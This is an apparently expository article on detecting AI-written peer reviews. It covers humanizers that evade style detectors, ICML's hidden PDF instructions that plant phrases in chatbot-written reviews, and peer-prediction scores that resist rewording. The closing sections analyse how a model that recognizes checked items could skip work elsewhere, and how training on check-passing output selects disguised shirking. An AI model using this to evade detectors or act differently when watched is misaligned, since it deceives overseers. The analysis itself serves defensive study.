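How much rewording lowers these estimates depends on how it is done. After Saha and colleagues humanized machine-written reviews, Pangram labelled 44.6% as "AI" and another 48.2% as "Mixed", and GPTZero labelled 86.7% as "AI". Both detectors did far better than on Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts. In the example, a detector that caught 45% of the reworded reports instead of 4% would give an estimate of 23%, still too low but much closer to the true 30%. Open detectors, including Binoculars, classified every humanized review as human, so a count based on them would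 miss all the reworded reviews.

Humanizing also raised the share of polished human reviews that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3.4% to 65.6%, while Pangram's rate rose only slightly. A conference that allowed polishing and used GPTZero could therefore accuse most of the honest reviewers who had humanized their reports as a precaution.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, made them responsible for its output, and announced penalties for violations. Enforcing the disclosure requirement still depends on detecting undisclosed use.

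### Hidden instructions in papers

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a method other than style detection to identify some reviewers who had violated its language model policies. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

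For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in any review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied out the answer would submit a review containing both. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

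ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, and deleted those reviews. Many ICML reviewers serve because they have submitted a paper themselves. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer serving on the paper's behalf had broken the rule. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

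The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that isn't an estimate of how common machine-written reviews were. The total includes Policy B reviews, which couldn't be among the 795, so the share within Policy A must be higher. The method also misses anyone who edits the phrases out, and Agarwal and colleagues state that it is easy to get around and was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period. They expected to catch only the most careless cases, yet they caught hundreds of reviewers in a field whose members know how language models work.

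Most of the 506 reviewers apparently didn't copy a chatbot's answer for every review. Before the deadline, the organizers found that most current models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. At an 80% rate, a reviewer who copied a chatbot's answer for each of four papers would have the phrases in at least three reviews about 82% of the time. But only one in ten of the 506 had them in more than half of their reviews. The others may have written some reviews themselves or edited some of the chatbot's answers more carefully.

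### Whether the hidden marks survive rewording

ICML took its method from Rao and colleagues, who had tested several kinds of mark on papers from ICLR 2024. These included a fixed five-word opening, a rare technical term in quotation marks, and an invented citation with a random surname and year. When an instruction to include the citation was placed in white text at the end of the file, models put the citation in 98.6% of their reviews.

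They then had other models paraphrase the marked reviews. The citation survived in 94% to 100% of them, depending on the paraphrasing model, and the technical term in 81% to 95%. The fixed opening never survived. A paraphraser is supposed to reword phrases such as "This paper explores" but keep anything that looks like content, such as a name and a year. Style detectors and word-list watermarks depend on wording, so the same paraphrasing would affect them much more than it affected the citations.

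Rao and colleagues used general models that paraphrase fairly faithfully. Commercial humanizers are less faithful. They often changed names, numbers and quotations in the audit by Wang and colleagues, so they might accidentally remove some citations and quoted terms. A reviewer who reads the report before submitting it might also question an irrelevant citation, so reviewers who read neither the paper nor the report are the most likely to be caught.

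A hidden instruction can be discovered or fail to work. When Rao and colleagues asked a chatbot whether a paper contained hidden text, it found the citation instruction in 19% of cases and the other two less often. Placing the instruction in the middle of the paper lowered its success rate to 46% for one technique and 21% for another. Developers want their models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, so the method may catch fewer people as models improve.

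The method's best feature is that it controls false accusations. Unlike a style detector, it needs no assumptions about how honest reviewers write, because Rao and colleagues drew each mark at random, independently of the review. If an honest review happens to contain k of the N possible marks, the chance that one of them is the paper's mark is k/N.

There were 109,989 possible citations. In 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, Rao and colleagues found an average of 0.032 of these citations per review, or about 320 in total. The chance of flagging any honest reviewer among the 10,022 is therefore at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%. When they added 100 marked machine reviews to this collection, the test, which guaranteed at most a 1% chance of any false flag, caught all 100 and made no false flags.

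The number of possible marks limits how strong such a guarantee can be, and there were only 1,200 possible openings. A standard correction for many tests would divide a 5% risk among the 10,022 reviews, allowing each a risk of one in 200,000. With only 1,200 openings, a chance match can't be that unlikely, so the test would never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues' method does better by setting aside reviews and marks that cause frequent chance matches, but at a 1% risk it still caught only 6% of the machine reviews marked this way.

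A match also means that a model had the paper's file when it produced text for the review, which is a more specific finding than machine wording. A reviewer who writes a report and gives a chatbot only the draft to polish won't pick up the mark, but one who also uploads the paper might, even after days of careful reading. Agarwal and colleagues therefore don't judge the quality of the flagged reviews and conclude only that the reviewers broke a rule they had accepted.

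Some scientists dislike the method. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the researcher Atito calls it a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some bad reviews without addressing the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who worked on both the study and ICML's effort, replies that it is "viable and feasible" and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. Rao and colleagues also warn that authors can use the same method to get more favourable chatbot reviews of their own papers.

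### Paid online work

Crowd workers do small online tasks for small payments, so they gain by finishing quickly. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. The estimate covers one task on one platform in the first year of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of the rate today.

Survey companies have long used attention checks, typically an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch people who click through without reading. These checks detect low effort without analyzing writing style, on the assumption that someone who skips the work will also skip the instructions. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks. Because a language model processes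 every question, a person who has one fill in the survey can do none of the work and still appear attentive. Westwood's result shows that this is possible, but not how many respondents do it.

### Machine text in the human reference sets

Machine-written summaries from paid workers and abstracts published in journals under a researcher's name can end up in collections of human writing. If developers use these collections as examples of human text, their detector may learn to accept machine text. Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist who founded the humanizer company HumanizeMy.ai, argues that this is already happening. In his account, a second model rewrites a machine draft until the usual signs of machine writing are gone, an editor accepts it, and the published text then counts as human.

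Mıhcı's evidence, described in TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing*, is a count of words in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, the frequency of words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but barely changed in mathematics. "Delve" appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts from 2024 and 0.12% of those from the first part of 2026.

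These counts are good evidence that models have influenced published abstracts, but they don't measure how much reworded text is in any detector's reference set. They can't easily identify reworded text, because successful rewording would remove the words Mıhcı counted. The decline of "delve" could come from humanizers, from newer models that use the word less, or from authors who delete it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and similar words became rarer in abstracts soon after researchers publicly linked them to ChatGPT in early 2024, which suggests that authors played some part. Mıhcı also sells a humanizer, and so has a commercial interest in the claim that detectors can't be trusted.

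Machine-written text among a detector's human examples can push its threshold too high. Kobak and colleagues estimated from more than 15 million abstracts that authors had AI help with writing or editing one in seven biomedical papers published in 2024, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Suppose a developer collects 700 recent abstracts as human examples, a model wrote 100 of them, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of the collection, which is seven abstracts. Even a detector that ranks every machine-written abstract above every human one would flag only seven of the 100, so it would catch only 7% of such texts. The real effect should be smaller, since people wrote many of the papers in Kobak's estimate and used a model only to edit them.

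*Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) examines detector training data contaminated by machine texts that still contain a chatbot's introductory phrases. A detector can learn to rely on those phrases, so adding one to a human text may get it flagged. A detector trained on cleaned data correctly classified 97.1% of human texts that began with such a phrase.

Developers can keep machine text out of their human examples by using only writing from before ChatGPT, as several of the audits did. But human writing has changed since then. Rao and colleagues note that reviewers pick up new terms, polish their prose with models where the rules allow it, and may start to write like the machine text they read. A detector developed with only older human writing may wrongly flag text with these changes as machine-written. This may partly explain why Pangram flagged some of Karr and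 colleagues' recent untouched abstracts but none of the older ones.

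## Experiments on tests that score information instead of style

A shared-information test scores a referee report by comparing it with an independent report on the same paper. It is useful to an editor who cares more about what a report contains than who worded it. Journals usually ask two or more people to review each paper. If two reviewers have read the paper carefully, one's report should help predict what is in the other's. A report by someone who never opened the paper should help much less, even if it is well written.

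The idea comes from economics, where it is called peer prediction. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed paying people for opinions that nobody can check, based on how well each person's report predicts someone else's. Their method required knowing in advance how honest people's reports relate to each other. This is difficult for star ratings, and it was infeasible for free text until language models could estimate how probable one text is given another.

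### An example with two reviewers

Suppose half of all submitted papers are sound and half are flawed, and each reviewer reports only a verdict. Two reviewers judge independently, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of papers. The probabilities of the four outcomes are:

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: flawed |
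|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: sound | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First reviewer: flawed | 0.09 | 0.41 |

If the verdicts were independent, all four probabilities would be 0.25. The first reviewer's score is the total variation distance between the real table and the independent one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, or ½ × (4 × 0.16) = 0.32.

If the first reviewer skims and is right only 70% of the time, the two agree on 66% of papers and the score falls to 0.16. A first reviewer who guesses agrees with the second on half of the papers and scores 0. If the careful reviewer instead has every report reworded, "the paper is sound" may become "I found no serious errors", but the verdicts and the table stay the same, so the score is still 0.32.

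Written reports have far more than two possible values, but the definition is the same. For a report X and an independent report Y on the same task, the f-mutual information is:

I_f(X;Y) = Σ p(x)·p(y) · f( p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )

The sum runs over all pairs of reports. The ratio compares how often two reports occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The function f can be any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation score in the example, and f(t) = t·log t gives Shannon mutual information, the standard measure in information theory.

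### Why rewording can't raise the true score

Suppose a program turns the report X into a new version X′ without any other information about Y. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that:

I_f(X′;Y) ≤ I_f(X;Y)

If the rewritten version predicted the other report better than the original did, anyone with the original could run the same rewriting program and make the same prediction, so the original must already have contained the information. The inequality covers light paraphrasing, ten rounds of humanizing, and rewriting by a model trained against a detector.

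It doesn't cover a reviewer who goes back to the paper and adds a new point, since the paper is a fresh source of information. It also doesn't guarantee that a score reflects the truth. A reviewer who always reports the opposite of their real verdict would agree with the second reviewer on 18% of papers, and the total variation score would again be 0.32. The reports are just as informative because anyone who knew about the habit could recover the real verdicts. An editor who didn't know would be badly misled.

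The guarantee also holds only on average. Two careful reviewers in the example still disagree on 18% of papers, so an editor who flagged every disagreement would have an 18% false-positive rate. Flagging only reviewers who disagreed with careful colleagues on at least nine of 20 papers would catch about 75% of guessers and wrongly flag about 0.5% of careful reviewers. A written report contains many separate judgements, so it should provide more information than a single verdict, but the score for one report can still be misleading by chance.

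### Estimating shared information with a language model

Nobody knows the true probability of every possible referee report, so a usable test has to estimate the score. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, gave one report to a language model and computed how probable the model then considered the other report. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GPPM, uses the logarithm of that probability as the score:

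GPPM score = log p(y | x)

A variant, GSPPM, also gives the model the paper's abstract, so a report that only restates the abstract does not help predict the other report. If a report depends only on the abstract, its true mutual information with the other report, given the abstract, is zero.

GEM, from Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, also subtracts how probable the other report was to begin with:

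GEM score = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

In the example, when the two reviewers agree, the first verdict raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.82, so the score is log(0.82/0.5), or 0.49. When they disagree, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and the score is log(0.18/0.5), or −1.02. The average over many papers is 0.22, which is the Shannon mutual information in natural logarithms. GEM-S makes the same calculation but conditions both probabilities on the abstract.

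One report can also help predict another because their authors write alike. GEM removes most of this effect by having a language model restate both reports in a uniform style before scoring them. Paraphrasing every text made Fast-DetectGPT worse, but GEM relies only on the content. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, restating the reports raised the rank correlation between the scores and an instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43, and GEM-S reached 0.48.

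TVD-MI needs no token probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, showed a language model two reports and asked whether they appeared to come from the same source. Some pairs really did, and others combined reports on different sources. The score is:

TVD-MI = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

A model that recognizes 90% of the real pairs and rejects 80% of the mixed ones scores 0.7, which is its detection rate (0.9) minus its false-positive rate (0.2). By the theorem that limits machine-text detectors, this difference can't exceed the total variation distance between the real and mixed pairs. Here that distance is the true mutual information, so apart from sampling error, a poor model can underestimate the mutual information but not overestimate it.

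### Reviews written from the abstract alone

The first experiments replaced human reviews with weaker ones and checked whether the scores fell. Lu and colleagues (2024) took reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2020, before reviewers could have used ChatGPT. When they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, the average GPPM score fell, and it fell further with GPT-3.5. GSPPM penalized both models' reviews more heavily than GPPM did. But both models received the whole paper, so the experiment tests reviewers' ability more than their effort.

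The GEM experiment more closely resembles shirking. Xu and colleagues (2024) took reviews of 300 ICLR 2023 papers and had Claude 3 Sonnet write replacements from the abstract alone. They compared GEM with an LLM judge, a language model that grades a text directly. The judge, GPT-4o, rated each review for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations.

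| Change to the review | LLM judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a review of the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge's scores reflected the missing sentences more clearly than GEM's did, but the judge gave higher scores to reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract. It also gave slightly higher scores for rewording and padding. A low-effort reviewer who asked a chatbot for a fluent review would therefore score well with this judge. GEM and GEM-S gave the abstract-only reviews lower scores and did not reward rewording or padding.

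Despite these averages, GEM-S is not a good test of individual reviews. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66, and GEM-S would catch only about 4% of the abstract-only reviews at a 1% false-positive rate. The judge's AUROC would be about 0.31, so it would usually rank the abstract-only review above the human one. GEM-S does score human reviews higher on average, and averaging a reviewer's scores over many papers would make the difference clearer.

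This is probably partly because honest reviewers often notice different things. If one reviewer questions the proof and the other questions the experiments, reading one report helps little in predicting the other once the abstract is known. A shirker then has little to lose.

### Asking whether two reports share a source

Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI on translations, summaries and peer reviews from ten collections. For each collection, they told GPT-4o-mini to do the task in about 30 ways. Some versions were faithful, some changed only the style, some distorted the content, and some took little effort. TVD-MI had to score a pair of faithful versions higher than a pair of one faithful version and one distorted or low-effort version.

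TVD-MI did this with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 in the nine collections of translations and summaries. In peer review, its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. An LLM judge that could see the source scored 0.48 there, and GPPM scored 0.42. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the difficulty to compression, since a review is about a twentieth as long as the paper and two honest reviewers may keep different parts.

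Their average scores suggest another problem. The table compares news summaries with reviews of 100 papers from ICLR 2023.

| Version | TVD-MI, news summaries | TVD-MI, peer reviews | LLM judge with the paper, peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.636 | 0.818 | 0.436 |
| Faithful | 0.702 | 0.901 | 0.698 |
| Low effort | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.539 |
| Misrepresents the paper's method | – | 0.758 | 0.615 |

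The model couldn't match a low-effort news summary to the right article because the summary would suit many articles, but a low-effort review was still easy to match. The reviewing model expanded very brief notes on the paper into a full review, which presumably still named the topic and main result. Two reviews that both mention graph neural networks for predicting traffic are obviously about the same paper, even if neither contains a useful criticism.

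The real human reviews scored lower than the low-effort ones, so an editor using a score threshold to catch low-effort reviews would flag the human ones first. This may be because nearly all the comparison reports came from GPT-4o-mini, and a person's report has less in common with a model's. The judge separated faithful from low-effort reviews better than TVD-MI did, but it ranked the human reviews last.

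Robertson and Koyejo also altered the surface of Reddit summaries in four ways, such as changing letter case and adding padding. TVD-MI's AUC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The AUC of the judge with access to the source fell to between 0.54 and 0.67, and the judge without access performed close to chance. All four changes slightly inflated TVD-MI's raw scores, but the scores still separated most good pairs from bad ones.

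### Checking one statement at a time

A vague question such as whether two reports share a source leaves the model free to rely on the topic. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, replaced it with many narrow ones. Their statement-level test has a language model split the other report into single claims and check whether the scored report supports each one. It then does the same with reports on other papers:

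score = share of claims supported in the matching report − share supported in unrelated reports

Suppose a careful review supports six of ten claims in the other reviewer's report and one of ten in reports on unrelated papers. Its score is the difference, 0.5. A review with praise for the writing and a request for more experiments might support three of ten claims in a report on any paper, so it scores 0. This matters for machine-written reviews because Zou and colleagues found many generic points in them.

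Xu and colleagues compared this test with GEM, TVD-MI and four LLM judges on seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They made some reports worse, for example by deleting sentences or by having a model write a new report from little more than the abstract. Other changes, such as rewording, padding, or making the tone more favourable or emphatic, added no information. A test failed if its average score didn't fall when reports were made worse, or if it rose after a change that added no information.

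| Test | Empty changes that raised the score (of 30) | Damage missed (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement-level test | 0 | 3 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| LLM judges | 18–26 | 4–10 |

The statement-level test and one of the judges used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. As a judge, it gave higher scores after 20 of the 30 empty changes. When it only checked claims, none of the changes raised the score. The difference must therefore come from the question and the scoring.

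TVD-MI's perfect result on empty changes is weaker evidence because its scores are noisy. Their 95% intervals are roughly ±0.09 to ±0.16 standard deviations, so the test could easily miss a small increase. This noise also helps explain why it missed 15 kinds of real damage. The statement-level test had intervals closer to GEM's and detected most of the damage, so its perfect result on empty changes is better evidence. However, the same team designed the comparison and the winning test, and other researchers have not yet repeated the result.

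GEM failed mostly on reviews from ICLR 2026, the setting that matters most to a journal, where five of the six empty changes raised its scores. Rewording had not raised GEM's scores on ICLR 2023 reviews in the 2024 experiment, but that experiment mainly asked a model to improve the language. In the 2026 experiment, the rewriting model could also reorganize the review. This raised GEM's average score by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge and 0.17 for GPT-5 mini. GEM's increase is small, but the data-processing inequality would rule out any increase if GEM measured the true mutual information.

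The statement-level test missed three times, all on texts that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from limited information. One miss was on news summaries based on the headline and first paragraph, and two were on answers to questions. The answers may have been no worse than the originals, because a capable model can answer a medical question from its own knowledge. The test did give lower scores to peer reviews that the model wrote from the abstract alone.

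The LLM judges still had the highest correlation with human ratings on untouched text. On two sets of student peer reviews, their rank correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for GEM and 0.20 and 0.47 for the statement-level test. An LLM judge may be the better choice for ranking reports whose authors aren't trying to raise their scores, but a reviewer can easily get a high score from one by having the report reworded.

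A judge is also at a disadvantage when it has less knowledge than the author. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), small language models scored answers from larger models, some of them deceptive. LLM judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction, which used essentially the same formula as GEM, worked well even when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. A small model may be unable to identify the right answer but can still measure whether one answer helps predict the others. The experiment tested false answers, so it doesn't measure how well the method detects skipped work.

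### How estimation error weakens the guarantee

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, which no test can measure exactly. Suppose the average score S is always within ε of the true value I, including for every reworded version of a report. Then:

S(reworded) ≤ I(reworded) + ε ≤ I(original) + ε ≤ S(original) + 2ε

Rewording can therefore raise the average score by up to 2ε. In the example with two reviewers, the careful reviewer scored 0.32 and the careless one 0.16, so an error of 0.08 in each direction would bring them level. Xu and colleagues, who derive this limit in the 2026 paper, point out that ε may be large for rewordings unlike anything in the language model's training data. Nobody has measured the largest possible error for any of these tests.

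Using a formula in place of a language model would avoid the model's errors but take more data. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, studied tests that use no prior information about how the two reviewers' reports relate. They required a score to obey the data-processing inequality and to be zero for unrelated reports. With three or fewer pairs of reports, the only such score with an unbiased estimate is one that is always zero. With four or five pairs of yes-or-no reports, exactly one other kind of score has an unbiased estimate. Shannon mutual information has none, however many pairs the editor collects.

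GEM can score a single pair of reports only because the language model has already learned how reports usually relate. The proof for GPPM likewise assumes that the model's predictions are close to the true probabilities. If the model is weak in a specialized field, the test may miss that two reviewers have found the same error in different parts of a proof.

Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation partly because of another limit on what samples can reveal. A method that has N pairs and assumes nothing about the distribution of reports can't certify more than log(2kN²) of Shannon information, except with a probability of about 1/k plus the method's own error rate. With 1,000 pairs and k = 100, that limit is about 28 bits, and each extra bit requires about 41% more pairs. For total variation, the corresponding limit is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is so close to the maximum of 1 that it hardly matters.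 A particular estimate of total variation can still be inaccurate.

### Agreement without work

Shared-information tests assume that two reports have something in common only because their authors looked at the same paper. Reviewers who use the same chatbot break this assumption. Suppose a chatbot is right about only 60% of papers but always gives the same verdict on the same paper. Two reviewers who copy its verdict always agree, and each scores 0.5, while two careful reviewers who are each right 90% of the time score only 0.32.

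When a careful reviewer is paired with someone who copied the chatbot, they agree on 58% of papers and the score is 0.08. Whether shirking pays therefore depends on how many others shirk. If a share q of the other reviewers copy the chatbot, the average scores are:

careful reviewer: 0.32 − 0.24q

chatbot user: 0.08 + 0.42q

The chatbot user scores higher once q exceeds about 36%. The real threshold is probably higher, because chatbots vary their answers and reviewers use different chatbots. But if a journal paid reviewers by their scores, they could all end up copying the same chatbot and getting excellent scores.

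Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that GEM might give GPT-4o the highest score if every reviewer submitted a report by GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that it gives the best expected score if everyone else is honest too. The proof assumes that all participants share the same beliefs about how reports relate. Qiu and colleagues also show that a large and varied group can approximately replace this assumption, but reviewers who all use one model aren't a varied group.

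Machine-written reviews may already be affecting the results. GEM gave abstract-only reviews lower scores on ICLR 2023 papers but not on ICLR 2026 papers, where Pangram had flagged many reviews as machine-written. If models wrote some of the reviews used for comparison, a new model-written review would have more in common with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 may also have inferred more from an abstract than Claude 3 Sonnet could in 2024, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

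An editor can avoid this problem by comparing each report with one written by somebody known to have read the paper. This takes some honest work for every paper tested, but the editor can use the same reference report for all the paper's reviewers.

### Overlap that helps nobody

A report can also share information with another report without being useful. In the 2024 experiments with GEM, several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer, even when GEM-S discounted the abstract. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models listed strengths and limitations that authors had stated in their papers, and that people left many of these out. When GEM-S also discounted a summary of those statements, the human reviewers scored highest. This agrees with Zou and colleagues' finding that models often repeat what the paper states.

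Discounting more of the paper can therefore make the score a better measure of critical thought. But the editor has to decide in advance which parts any reviewer could have copied. If the editor discounts only the abstract, a shirker who has a model repeat the limitations section still gets credit for it.

Conversely, an expert who spots a fatal error in ten minutes gets no credit for it if the other reviewer missed it, because that point doesn't help predict anything in the other report. A dull summary of the results might score higher. Robertson and Koyejo therefore describe TVD-MI as a signal of shared information to use alongside expert judgement, and warn against ranking people by it alone.

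A reviewer who knows about the test could exploit this by adding details that other reviewers of the same paper are likely to mention. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the reviewer takes the details from the paper and doesn't just reword an existing report. The statement-level test discounts claims that would suit any paper, but details specific to this paper can still earn credit when they are useless to the editor.

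None of these experiments tested an author who keeps changing a report to raise its score. Xu and colleagues' 2026 comparison used a fixed list of changes, and they recommend that future tests include an adversary who searches for new ones. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test an author who deliberately maximizes overlap with other reports. Some style detectors held up against a single paraphrase but not against rewriting guided by detector scores. Shared-information tests have a theoretical protection that style detectors lack, but it covers only changes that add no information about the paper, and only up to the estimation error.

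## What follows when the shirker is a supervised person or an AI model

A detector can deter shirking even if it misses most reports from skipped reviews, because a reviewer who risks a heavy penalty may decide to do the work. Suppose skipping a review saves effort worth 10 units and the penalty for getting caught is 100. If the detector catches 20% of these reports, a shirker loses 20 on average to save 10, so shirking isn't worthwhile. If rewording the report takes effort worth 1 and cuts the detection rate to 2%, the average loss, including the rewording, falls to 3, which makes shirking worthwhile. StealthRL lowered average detection by more than a factor of ten.

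The editor can respond by checking the work itself on a random sample of reports, for example by having an expert reread the paper and question the reviewer. Let s be the share of reports the editor checks this way, and assume that a check always exposes skipped work. A shirker who rewords the report escapes with probability 0.98 × (1 − s), so honesty pays when:

1 + 100 × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − s)] > 10

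This gives s > 7.1%. If a spot check exposes only half of the skipped work, the editor has to check twice as many reports.

Without any detector, the editor would have to check 10% of reports. The detector therefore saves some work even though shirkers can evade it, because they have to pay for the rewording and still run a small risk. But false accusations can cancel this benefit. If the editor also punishes honest reviewers whom the detector wrongly flags, honesty becomes less attractive:

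| What the editor uses | Spot checks needed |
|---|---|
| No detector | 10.0% |
| Detector with no false positives | 7.1% |
| Detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest reports | 8.2% |
| Detector that wrongly flags 3% of honest reports | 10.2% |

In the last row, the editor would be better off without the detector. The gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate deters shirking, and rewording shrinks that gap. Honest authors also have a reason to reword. If Pangram flags them as often as it flagged recent untouched abstracts in the audit by Karr and colleagues, and each flag is a loss of 100, then humanizing is a loss of 1 but prevents an average loss of 11.6.

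An editor can avoid most of this harm by responding to a flag with a spot check instead of a penalty. The numbers are invented, and real reviewers can only guess their chance of being caught.

### Rules that people respond to

The editor's problem belongs to strategic classification, the study of rules that people can react to. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.

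Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a pupil's home to predict success. Parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that pupils with at least 50 books at home really are suitable, that each extra book costs 0.1, and that families will spend anything less than 2 to get in. If the school accepts anyone with 50 books, every family with 31 to 49 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 69 instead, a family with 50 will buy the missing 19 for 1.9, but a family with 49 won't, because it would have to spend 2. The school then accepts exactly the right pupils, but many of their families have had to buy useless books.

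Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find nearly optimal rules of this kind when the cost function for changes has a suitable form. For general cost functions, the problem is NP-hard. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduces their experimental setting. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54%, barely above chance, once people could respond to it. A classifier that correctly anticipated the responses reached about 80%.

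A stricter threshold works for the school because 20 books cost twice as much as 10. But rewording a draft with a humanizer costs about the same however machine-like the draft is, so a style detector with a stricter threshold would mostly force honest reviewers to buy humanizers too. Spot checks are effective because they test whether a report can withstand questions from someone who knows the paper, and such a report takes nearly as much work to fake as to write honestly.

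### Limits on queries, secrecy and rotation

In the example, shirking is no longer worthwhile once rewording costs more than 8. An editor could try to raise that cost by limiting how often people can query the detector. This makes it harder for a reviewer to test drafts one at a time, but a company that trains a rewriter can spread the cost over all its customers. Nicks and colleagues usually spent $150 or less on queries, which is at most 15 cents each when split among 1,000 users.

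Secrecy can also backfire. Suppose the school hides its threshold of 69 books, and families guess from earlier applicants that it is 68. Families with 49 to 67 books buy enough to reach 68, and the school rejects them all. Because of this one-book error, every suitable pupil who started with 50 to 68 books loses a place.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity. They compare a rule's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of it with its error rate when they know it. Even a good estimate can lead to many errors, because people who adjust their features tend to end up at the boundary. The price can also be negative, since wrong guesses sometimes correct the rule's mistakes. In experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections.

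Frequent rule changes don't necessarily help either. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, where each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it. In some worst cases, the decision-maker makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. These bounds apply to rules chosen without randomness, so they don't show whether random changes would work better.

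Schools and banks have a particular reason to worry about keeping their rules secret, because suitable applicants also have to adjust to those rules. An honest reviewer can submit the report without adjusting to a detector, so hiding the detector should do less harm to an editor, unless honest reviewers start rewriting their reports to sound more human as a precaution.

Random rotation can help if the detectors are different enough. Suppose the editor picks one of four detectors at random for each report, and a rewriter has reduced one detector's catch rate to 2%. Shirking stops being worthwhile if each of the other three still catches more than about 11% of shirked reports. Four versions of the same method probably wouldn't do this, because text that evades one detector tends to evade related ones.

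### When the author expects the check

A language model may know about a check without ever querying it, because its training data may include papers that describe the check. A reviewer can learn about the check by reading the same papers. This knowledge suggests a way to evade a detector that looks for predictable wording, but if the check is an expert rereading 7% of papers, it suggests only that skipping the work is risky.

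This advantage depends on the author not knowing which reports the editor will check. If a model can recognize half of the checked papers, perhaps because the editor reuses them, it could work carefully on those and skip the rest. A 7% checking rate would then catch skipped work only as often as a 3.5% rate would. An editor can prevent this by waiting until the reports arrive and then choosing at random which ones to check. Checks that use specially prepared papers, such as ones with a planted error, are easier to recognize.

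### When the score is part of the reward

Training gives a model much more opportunity to adapt to a check than a few queries do. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a model on the reports that pass a check. At the start, the model writes ten careful reports for every disguised one, which looks careful even though the model skipped the work. The check passes 90% of careful reports and 95% of disguised ones. If each new version of the model reproduces the mix that passed, the ratio of disguised to careful reports grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 per round. After 50 rounds, disguised reports outnumber careful ones by about three to two.

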